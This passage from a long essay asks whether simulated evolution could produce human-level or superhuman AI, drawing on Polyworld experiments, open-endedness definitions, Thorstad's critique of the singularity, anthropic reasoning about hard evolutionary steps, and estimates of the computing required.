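For example, suppose 16 lineages start on level 1, the simplest possible. In each round, half of the lineages on every level move up one and half move down one, except that those on level 1 that would move down stay where they are. After four rounds, six are on level 1, four on level 2, four on level 3, one on level 4 and one on level 5. The average has risen from 1 to about 2.2, although nothing favoured complexity. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven trend, in which selection favours the upward moves.

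*Evolutionary Trends* describes one way to tell whether a trend is passive, by comparing an ancestor well above the lower limit of complexity with its descendants. In a passive trend, the descendants are as likely to be simpler than the ancestor as more complex. In *Evolution and Complexity*, Miconi (2008) argues that complexity does increase in evolution, but that the trend is best understood as passive.

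Some biologists take the survival of bacteria as evidence against a driven trend towards complexity, because such a trend should have made even the simplest organisms more complex. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, replies that bacteria and large animals mostly do not compete, and that animals give bacteria more places to live. Selection could therefore favour complexity in animals and leave bacteria as they are.

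For evolving minds, a random walk differs from a steady drive mainly in speed. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long, compared with ten times as long under a steady drive. A random walk also has no tendency to keep what is useful.

### Good enough in Polyworld

Larry Yaeger, the creator of Polyworld, found a way to separate the two trends by experiment. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns ran Polyworld normally and recorded every birth and death. They then ran it again from the same starting point without selection, choosing at random which agents bred and died, much like the "shadow" that Bedau and colleagues used. They repeated this pair of runs to make ten pairs in all, and each run lasted 30,000 steps,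 or about 400 generations.

To measure the complexity of an agent's neural network, they used the formula

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | the other neurons)

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures how unpredictable its activity is. The sum adds up how unpredictable each neuron remains to someone who already knows what all the others are doing. Three neurons that are each active half the time show how it works:

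| How the neurons behave | H(X), in bits | Sum, in bits | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The third is active when exactly one of the others is | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The score is highest when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

The original agents were too simple to sustain their numbers and had to evolve or die out. For about 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster in runs with selection than in runs without it, so selection was driving the increase. Complexity then levelled off in the runs with selection, and by about step 7,000 the runs without selection had caught up. The runs without selection ended with more complex networks on average, although their agents never learned to gather where the food was. In seven of the ten runs with selection, complexity stayed roughly level to the end. In the other three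 it rose again after step 20,000, apparently because the agents had evolved a better way of living.

Yaeger and colleagues say the plateau occurred because the agents had become "good enough". The world had two patches of food, and an agent that stayed in one of them and kept trying to eat and mate did well. Most further changes to its brain made it do worse. Selection did not favour more complex brains even though Yaeger had set neurons and connections to use no energy in these experiments, so energy use does not explain the plateau.

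Yaeger also tried selecting agents directly for neural complexity. Complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the normal runs, but most of the agents evolved to spin in tight circles and ignore food and one another. Their behaviour later became more varied, but they still did not look for food. Selecting for a measurable sign of intelligence may therefore increase that sign without making agents more intelligent.

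Yaeger and colleagues expected richer worlds to produce more complex brains. Later work by Larissa Albantakis and others gives some support for this. They studied "animats", simulated creatures with small evolved networks that play a simple game. According to Medical Xpress' *Complex environments push 'brain' evolution* (2015), the animats' networks integrated more information over thousands of generations, but only in a harder version of the game. A harder game favours this increase only until the creatures are good enough at it too.

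### Rivals and harder tasks

In an arms race, the standard for "good enough" keeps rising. When foxes become better at catching rabbits, the rabbits that survive are harder to catch, which favours still better foxes. But the contest may reward speed, armour or poison instead of intelligence, as Evosphere rewarded hitting hard. A population can also keep changing forever without improving if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

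Competition within a social species looks more promising. Lying gets harder as others get better at spotting lies, whereas foraging does not get harder as the forager becomes cleverer. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates evolved their intelligence largely to deal with one another. For such dealings to be possible in a virtual world, its inhabitants would have to recognise individuals and remember what they did. The Harvard foragers cannot do this because they have no memory.

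The best-known artificial arms race is a hide-and-seek experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. Teams of simulated agents played in a space with walls, boxes and ramps, and both sides could lock objects in place. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored when they could see a hider. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

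At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Both sides then developed tactics that nobody had directly rewarded. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders responded by locking the ramps away before the seekers could move. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor, which the designers had not realised was possible. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes too.

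The agents learned through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. This was not evolution, because no agent reproduced or died. The experiment still shows that rivals can set each other harder problems without a programmer inventing them. But the game had few objects to use, and the researchers reported no further stage after the hiders locked everything.

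Later projects made the tasks harder automatically. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, learned in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and its training favoured the tasks it could learn most from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month, and attributes this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of AdA's network.

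*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that varies the surroundings and the opponents together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of settings in which the learner does much worse than it could. It pairs settings with opponents because the hardest opponent overall may not be the hardest on a particular racetrack. During training, laser-tag arenas gained more walls and racetracks gained sharper turns, but the games themselves stayed the same. The learners, like those in hide-and-seek, used reinforcement learning.

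### Does superintelligence have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that it does. In their definition, an observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict the later ones. They write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, in which E means the average over chance:

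- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: seeing more items always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

In this invented example, the errors grow from left to right (novelty) and shrink from top to bottom (learnability):

| Items seen so far | Error on item 40 | Error on item 50 | Error on item 60 |
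|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, it never becomes harder to predict. Neither is a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels, because past channels do not help the observer predict the next. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from it.

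Hughes and colleagues define a superhuman AI as one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Such an AI would have to keep finding solutions that surprise people, and they think it unlikely that anyone could collect a fixed dataset that would teach it to do so. Instead, it would have to make discoveries, test them and build on the results, as scientists do. They consider AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from, although it could only play Go.

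The argument is that every superintelligence is open-ended. For evolution to produce one, open-endedness would have to lead to superintelligence, and it may not. The claim that every superintelligence is open-ended is also open to question, because a superhuman system might produce things that people cannot learn from at all. Hughes and colleagues accept that it would then no longer be open-ended for human observers.

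Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward, and call this amount the reward's bit-equivalent. If one of eight boxes contains a prize, an agent can win one time in eight with no knowledge, but to win every time it needs three bits, enough to pick out one box in eight. On their definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. The box environment is not open-ended, because no strategy can use more than three bits.

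They prove that several standard problems fail this test, including some with infinitely many options, and they construct one that passes. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each adding or subtracting a fixed, unknown amount when on. About one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that studies only the first 100 switches can never use more than 100 bits, but one that gradually extends its search can keep improving for ever.

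This definition comes closer to what evolving a mind requires, because it counts only knowledge that improves performance. But so far it covers only problems in which an agent's choices do not change its surroundings, which rules out anything like an ecosystem. The agent with the switches also learns an ever longer list of facts without becoming more intelligent.

### Past the human level

If evolution in a virtual world reached human-level intelligence, there are good reasons to think it could go further. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal and sends signals at no more than about 120 metres per second. None of these limits applies to a program. People also differ in how well they reason, and part of the difference is heritable, so by the breeder's equation selection could still raise the average. Humans may simply be the first species clever enough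 to build computers, in which case there is nothing special about their level of intelligence. In Go, programs surpassed the best human players without stalling at their level.

For these reasons, better minds are possible, but selection would not necessarily keep favouring them. Polyworld's agents stopped improving once they could feed and mate reliably, and human-level creatures in a comfortable world might stop for the same reason. To prevent this, the programmers would have to supply problems that they could not solve themselves. They could do so because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, it can be extremely hard to find the two large prime factors of a number, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick. Competition between equally able rivals would also keep favouring intelligence, provided that better thinking still helped them win.

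Evolved minds might also take over from evolution and design their successors. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence assumes that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionally more intelligent system. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and grows almost 14,000-fold in a hundred.

### Thorstad's objections to runaway growth

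In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that such growth would last. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that self-improvement would then quickly make them many times more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, especially since rapid growth usually slows down. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

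One reason gains in intelligence may slow is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Even a small decline compounds, so if each generation's improvement is nine-tenths of the previous one (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence never reaches 2.7 times its original level.

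Progress could still accelerate even if the problems get harder, because more intelligent systems could also do more research. Suppose each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, but also doubles the rate at which the systems can work. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, they take 12, 18 and 27 months. Thorstad notes that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already allow for diminishing returns. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the work required grows faster than the rate of work, and nobody knows which grows faster for minds beyond the human level.

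Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time became instantaneous, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Chip factories take time to build, energy supplies are limited, and transistors cannot shrink much below the size of an atom. These limits count strongly against growth in hours or days, but less strongly against superintelligence itself, since there is no reason for a physical limit to lie just above human ability, and designers can sometimes replace a slow step with a different method.

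Another objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad points out that in chess and Go, exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, and 800 points to a hundred to one. A linear rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. General intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what "exponential" would mean for it, which is a problem both for Thorstad's objection and for predictions of an intelligence explosion.

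The same problem affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, who divides the effort that goes into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be faster still, and in one of Bostrom's models intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. For this model, Bostrom assumed that computer capacity had been doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the research needed to keep transistor counts doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that transistor counts do not measure intelligence.

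The 18-fold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's conclusion less than it seems to. A doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip in the early 1970s and billions by 2014, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's conclusion would largely hold. Thorstad's case therefore rests mainly on the claim that intelligence is not proportional to transistor count, which is plausible but hard to make precise without a unit of intelligence.

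Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers supports the assumption of proportional improvement by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also fails to separate intelligence from skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have done the same work.

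A project to evolve superintelligence could still succeed without an intelligence explosion, slowly and through many modest improvements. Thorstad says diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what people already know. But if improvement is slow, the programmers cannot count on the first human-level minds to produce superintelligence quickly. They would have to keep the simulation running and keep its problems hard enough that the benefits of greater intelligence outweigh its drawbacks.

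## What does the evolution of humans show about the odds?

Nothing that has evolved in a virtual world so far comes close to a mind. The main reason to think evolution could produce one is that it already has on Earth. But a single success is weak evidence, and the evidence is also biased, because if evolution had not produced minds here, nobody would exist to observe the failure.

### Chalmers's argument

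Chalmers states the argument from evolution in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. The things that might prevent AI are disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate efforts to stop it.

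The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that people have foresight and evolution had none. A critic could reply that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers answers by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes premise 2 easier to accept, and a critic who believes in miracles or extraordinary luck now has to reject premise 1.

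The change makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it. A lucky event doesn't have to be a miracle. Ordinary physical processes can make a coin land heads a hundred times in a row. Similarly, human intelligence could have evolved by ordinary natural selection and still have been a fluke. Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a reasonable initial case.

### Two versions of the argument

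Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that Chalmers treats as one. Both start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that, if it did, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

The next step in the argument from problem difficulty is that what is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers, who will therefore probably manage it before long by some method. This version depends on the ingenuity of engineers. In a set of slides, Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound. His reasoning is that if blind search found something, people with theories and plans should find it with less effort. That is plausible, but the confidence in engineers needs a basis other than evolution. Someone who is confident enough in engineers doesn't need the argument, because engineers have also made things that evolution never did, such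 as nuclear reactors.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds the premise that computers will soon be able to run as much evolution as it took to produce us. This version depends on computing power, and it matters most for virtual evolution because it concerns repeating the process, not just matching the result.

Both versions fail if human intelligence was extremely hard to evolve. In Shulman and Bostrom's Non-hard Intelligence scenario, the path from simple nervous systems to human brains is smooth, and most planets with life end up with human-level minds. In their Hard Intelligence scenario, there is no smooth path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level minds.

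Our existence is not a reliable reason to favour Non-hard Intelligence, because in both scenarios every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In this case, the planets where evolution failed have no observers.

### God's Coin Toss

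Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. One of these people, Ana, knows all this and then learns that her room is one of the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

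Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), Ana should reason as if she were a random member of her reference class, the group of observers she counts herself among. If that group is everyone God created, heads and tails are equally likely until she learns her room number. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

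Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), Ana should also take her own existence as evidence that there are many observers. She multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in her situation. Before she learns her room number, that gives ½ × 10 = 5 for heads and ½ × 1,000 = 500 for tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once she knows she is in one of the first ten rooms, ten people would be in her situation either way, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

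| | Probability of heads before Ana learns her room number | After she learns it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, since every member of the class comes from a planet where it evolved. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

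SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves on every suitable planet, though. It favours worlds with many observers in our situation, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved very quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, which could mean thousands of failures for each success.

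### What each assumption costs

The best-known objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher, which Häggström (2022) calls a large part of the reason Bostrom prefers SSA. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

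SIA also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if there was any chance of this to begin with. It greatly raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation, because an advanced civilisation might run vast numbers of minds with experiences like ours. If we do live in a simulation, the fossil record might not describe anything that really happened. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) object that SIA would undermine any scientific result that implied a smaller number of observers.

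SSA has problems too, because its answers depend on the reference class and there is no agreed way to choose one. If Ana's class included only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, learning her room number would not change her mind about the coin.

SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely. A random human has a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, but only one in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. Someone who uses SSA with all humans as the reference class should therefore consider the smaller total 1,000 times as likely as the larger, which means humanity will probably end earlier. Most people find it hard to believe that they could learn this from their place in the order of births. SIA avoids the conclusion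 because it assigns more probability to larger populations, which exactly cancels the effect.

Daniel Whitmire has a different reason for rejecting the idea that our existence is uninformative. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) explains his reasoning with a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. To judge whether the coin is fair after ten heads, someone should compare the 1 in 1,024 chance of that result with a fair coin to its certainty with a two-headed coin. They should not treat the heads as certain because they have already happened. Whitmire argues that we should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

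The comparison is imperfect, because people can see a coin land either way, but nobody could have seen Earth remain lifeless. Even if Whitmire is right, the practical gain may be small. Baak and Snoek apply his reasoning to the whole observable universe and calculate that each habitable planet's chance of producing a technological species is probably above 2.5 in 10²⁴. That rules out odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as long as planets beyond the observable universe don't count, but odds of one in 400 billion trillion would be no more useful to someone planning to simulate a single planet.

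### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the evidence has to come from things that observers would not necessarily find. Selection effects guarantee that intelligence evolved once among our ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved a second time or in other animals.

Suppose, for example, we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers like us or on all of them. We would be here whether or not bats had echolocation, so the fact that they do makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

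Several animals have evolved clever behaviour independently of us. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and for their size they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. Our ancestors split from those of crows about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

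These cases count against the idea that it takes extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use. That is a large part of what virtual evolution would have to accomplish. But Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution:

- Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. A chess program plays better than any human, but nobody can easily extend it to other tasks. An octopus's brain might likewise be a dead end.
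- The animals may share a lucky inheritance. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that were already present in a common ancestor. Nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom count as having evolved only once, might be another piece of luck.
- They also share a planet, so a rare feature of Earth could have helped all of them.
- None of these animals reached the human level, so an improbable step could still lie between a crow and a person.

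The biologist Ernst Mayr emphasized that last gap, arguing that only one of about 50 billion species had evolved intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there may be many routes to intelligence, each unlikely but together quite probable. Also, even if species like ours evolve easily, we would not expect to meet a second one, because the first to develop technology can take over the planet and stop others from following.

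Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether human intelligence is unique. They find that other animals use tools, think abstractly, communicate and pass on learned behaviour, and they regard most of the differences from humans as matters of degree. Human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, such as the Neanderthals.

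Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of language in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. The code also helps to specify its own interpreter, as genes do for the machinery that reads them. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that only a narrow path leads to such a system and that small disturbances can easily push evolution off it. If they are right about language, the intelligence of crows is weak evidence that anything like a human will evolve.

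### Hard steps

The dates of events in Earth's history are also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took about as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable, to within a factor of about two. This is odd, because the time evolution takes depends on biology, while the time available depends on the Sun. If evolution usually needed much less time than the Sun allows, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually needed much more, intelligent life would never appear on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and is therefore rare.

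On this account, our ancestors got through one or more hard steps, necessary changes that usually would not happen in the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this with throwing a die, where two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose that planets stay habitable for six rounds of a billion years each, and that intelligence requires two steps in a fixed order. In each round, a planet has a one in 1,000 chance of taking its next step. There are 15 ways to choose two rounds out of six, and each has a chance of about one in a million, so about 15 planets in a million will succeed. On average, one of them finishes in the second round, two in the third, three in the fourth, four in the fifth and five in the sixth. Late finishes are more common because there are more earlier rounds in which the first step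 could have happened.

If the second step were a thousand times harder, only about 15 planets in a billion would succeed, but their dates would follow the same pattern. The dates are therefore some evidence of how many hard steps there were, but almost none of how hard they were.

The economist Robin Hanson made the same point with locks. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and they take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five in time, the three hardest locks take about the same time on average. Even if one of those three normally took a million years, it would take an average of only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

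For n hard steps, Carter's formulas are:

average finishing time = window × n/(n + 1)

average time left = window/(n + 1)

The "window" is the time for which the planet is habitable. With a window of six billion years, they give:

| Hard steps | Average finishing time (billion years) | Average time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 5.94 | 0.06 |

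Carter originally assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about ten billion years, of which nearly half had passed, and so estimated one or two hard steps. Later climate research suggested that only about a billion years remain, so Carter raised the estimate to five, or six if life began on Mars.

This is partly encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve a mind. With about a billion years left, it is very unlikely that there were hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. So evolution did not need a continuous run of luck to build the human brain. But a single step could be arbitrarily improbable, and that would be enough to defeat the argument from evolution.

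The model assumes that a step is permanent once a planet has taken it, but an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms that had taken one. Given this risk, a planet is more likely to complete all the steps if the remaining ones follow quickly. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes this effect. Carter's formulas would then underestimate the number of hard steps.

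### How rare, according to the dates?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's reasoning into a statistical estimate. They considered four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assumed almost no knowledge of how long each should take, and spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from a bacterium's division time to ten billion billion years. Then they updated on the actual dates, correcting for the selection effect.

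Before the dates were taken into account, there was an 18 per cent probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than one in 100 chance of completing all four transitions. Including the dates lowered this probability to 0.03 per cent. Most of the remaining probability was on chances worse than one in 10²⁴.

The dates alone do not support such extreme figures. They rule out transitions that usually happen fast, but they fit a typical wait of a hundred billion years about as well as one of a billion billion. The probability given to the longest waits depends on the range of waits that the researchers assumed at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that a range short enough to make intelligence common would be unreasonably narrow. In a model with three transitions, for example, they would have to assume that none takes more than about 40 billion years on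 average just to get a 10 per cent probability that a planet's chance of producing intelligence is better than one in ten. Their result also disappears under SIA.

### Waiting for oxygen

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter could think of no reason why intelligence should have arrived so late if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that it arrived late because conditions on Earth were unsuitable earlier. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth could not have supported humans for the first 91 per cent of its history, however lucky evolution had been.

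This changes Carter's calculation. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in about a billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through it, which is earlier than we would expect even if there were only one hard step.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would know about them. In other cases, the first organisms to take a step may have left no opportunity for others to take it.

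Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one of the changes might have been waiting for the right conditions. But he points out that the gaps between them are roughly equal to each other and to the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict both patterns, which otherwise look like a remarkable coincidence. He adds that something must explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space, and that if nothing in our past was improbable, there must be a very large obstacle ahead.

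The even spacing is weaker evidence than it sounds. Mills and colleagues estimate gaps of 0.5 to 1.4 billion years between the five most popular candidate hard steps, and people chose those candidates partly because they looked important. Carter notes that even in the hard-steps model, the dates should vary by about as much as the gaps between them. An obstacle to space travel would explain why we see no alien civilizations, even if minds were not hard to evolve.

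The rise of oxygen does not settle the matter either. Carter regards it as a product of evolution, and possibly of a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a delay for oxygen to their model, easy steps became more probable, but the model still put over 60 per cent of the probability on chances below one in a trillion. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they suggest a test. If their alternative is right, telescopes should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets.

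### One simulated Earth or many?

If one in ten Earth-like planets produces human-level minds, a programmer simulating such planets would need to run ten on average to get one success. If the chance is one in a million, the programmer would need a million simulations on average, and a million times the computation of simulating a single Earth. If it is one in 10²⁴, evolving a mind this way would still be possible in principle, but no one could ever run enough simulations to do it.

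But a programmer could skip some of the steps in human evolution. If the improbable step was the genetic code or the complex cell, a virtual world can start with a working substitute, since programs are already written in a language that a processor can run. An improbable step in the evolution of brains or human language would be much harder to skip, because the simulation is supposed to produce them.

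The remedy also depends on what held evolution up. Hanson distinguishes several kinds of step, and a virtual world could treat them differently:

| What held evolution up | What a programmer could do |
|---|---|
| Conditions were not yet right, as with oxygen | Start with the right conditions |
| A useful change was rare, but evolution could keep trying | Run the world for longer, or run many worlds |
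| Evolution had only one chance, and usually settled on a bad design | Go back to before that point and try again |

A virtual world has no ageing Sun, so evolution there can continue until the computing budget runs out. A programmer can also save the world's state. Suppose that intelligence takes three hard steps, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in the lifetime of a planet. In nature, all three must happen on the same planet, which would occur on about one planet in a billion, or fewer. A programmer could run copies of the first stage until one succeeded, after about 1,000 attempts, and then start the next stage from that copy. Completing all three steps this way would take about 3,000 runs.

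This works only if the programmer can recognise a successful step. Tool use would be easy to recognise, but a small change in the wiring of a simple brain that becomes important much later might not be. Shulman and Bostrom worry about early dead ends in the evolution of nervous systems. If the first nervous system to evolve is usually a poor one, and animals with it spread everywhere before a better one can appear, intelligence will not evolve on most planets. On the few where it does, it will arrive without unusual delay, so the dates in Earth's history cannot rule this out.

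The evidence from other animals is most encouraging about the path from a simple nervous system to something like a crow's brain. Humans are the only example of evolution going further. If a team's simulated creatures became as clever as crows and then stopped improving, the team would not know whether it needed ten more runs or ten billion.

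## How much computing would it take?

Even if a single simulated Earth were enough, we would still need a computer able to run it. Most estimates of the computing required start from how much calculation animals' nervous systems have done since they first evolved, and treat that as a rough measure of what it takes to evolve a mind.

The estimates use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point calculation, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.7. FLOPS means floating-point calculations per second, so a machine that runs at 10 FLOPS for a minute does 600 FLOP. A year has about 30 million seconds, so mistaking a speed for a year's total gives an error of a factor of about 30 million.

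### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count the neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to account for all other animals, which brings the total to 10²⁵. Before farming, humans accounted for less than a ten-millionth of that, since there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each.

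The computing power needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation has to include. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation also has to run a billion times faster than nature. The last column of the table is therefore 10²⁵ neurons × the computing power per neuron × 10⁹.

| Type of simulation | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
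| Abstract, treating groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. It would be right only if simulating each neuron took 0.001 FLOPS, or one calculation every 17 minutes.

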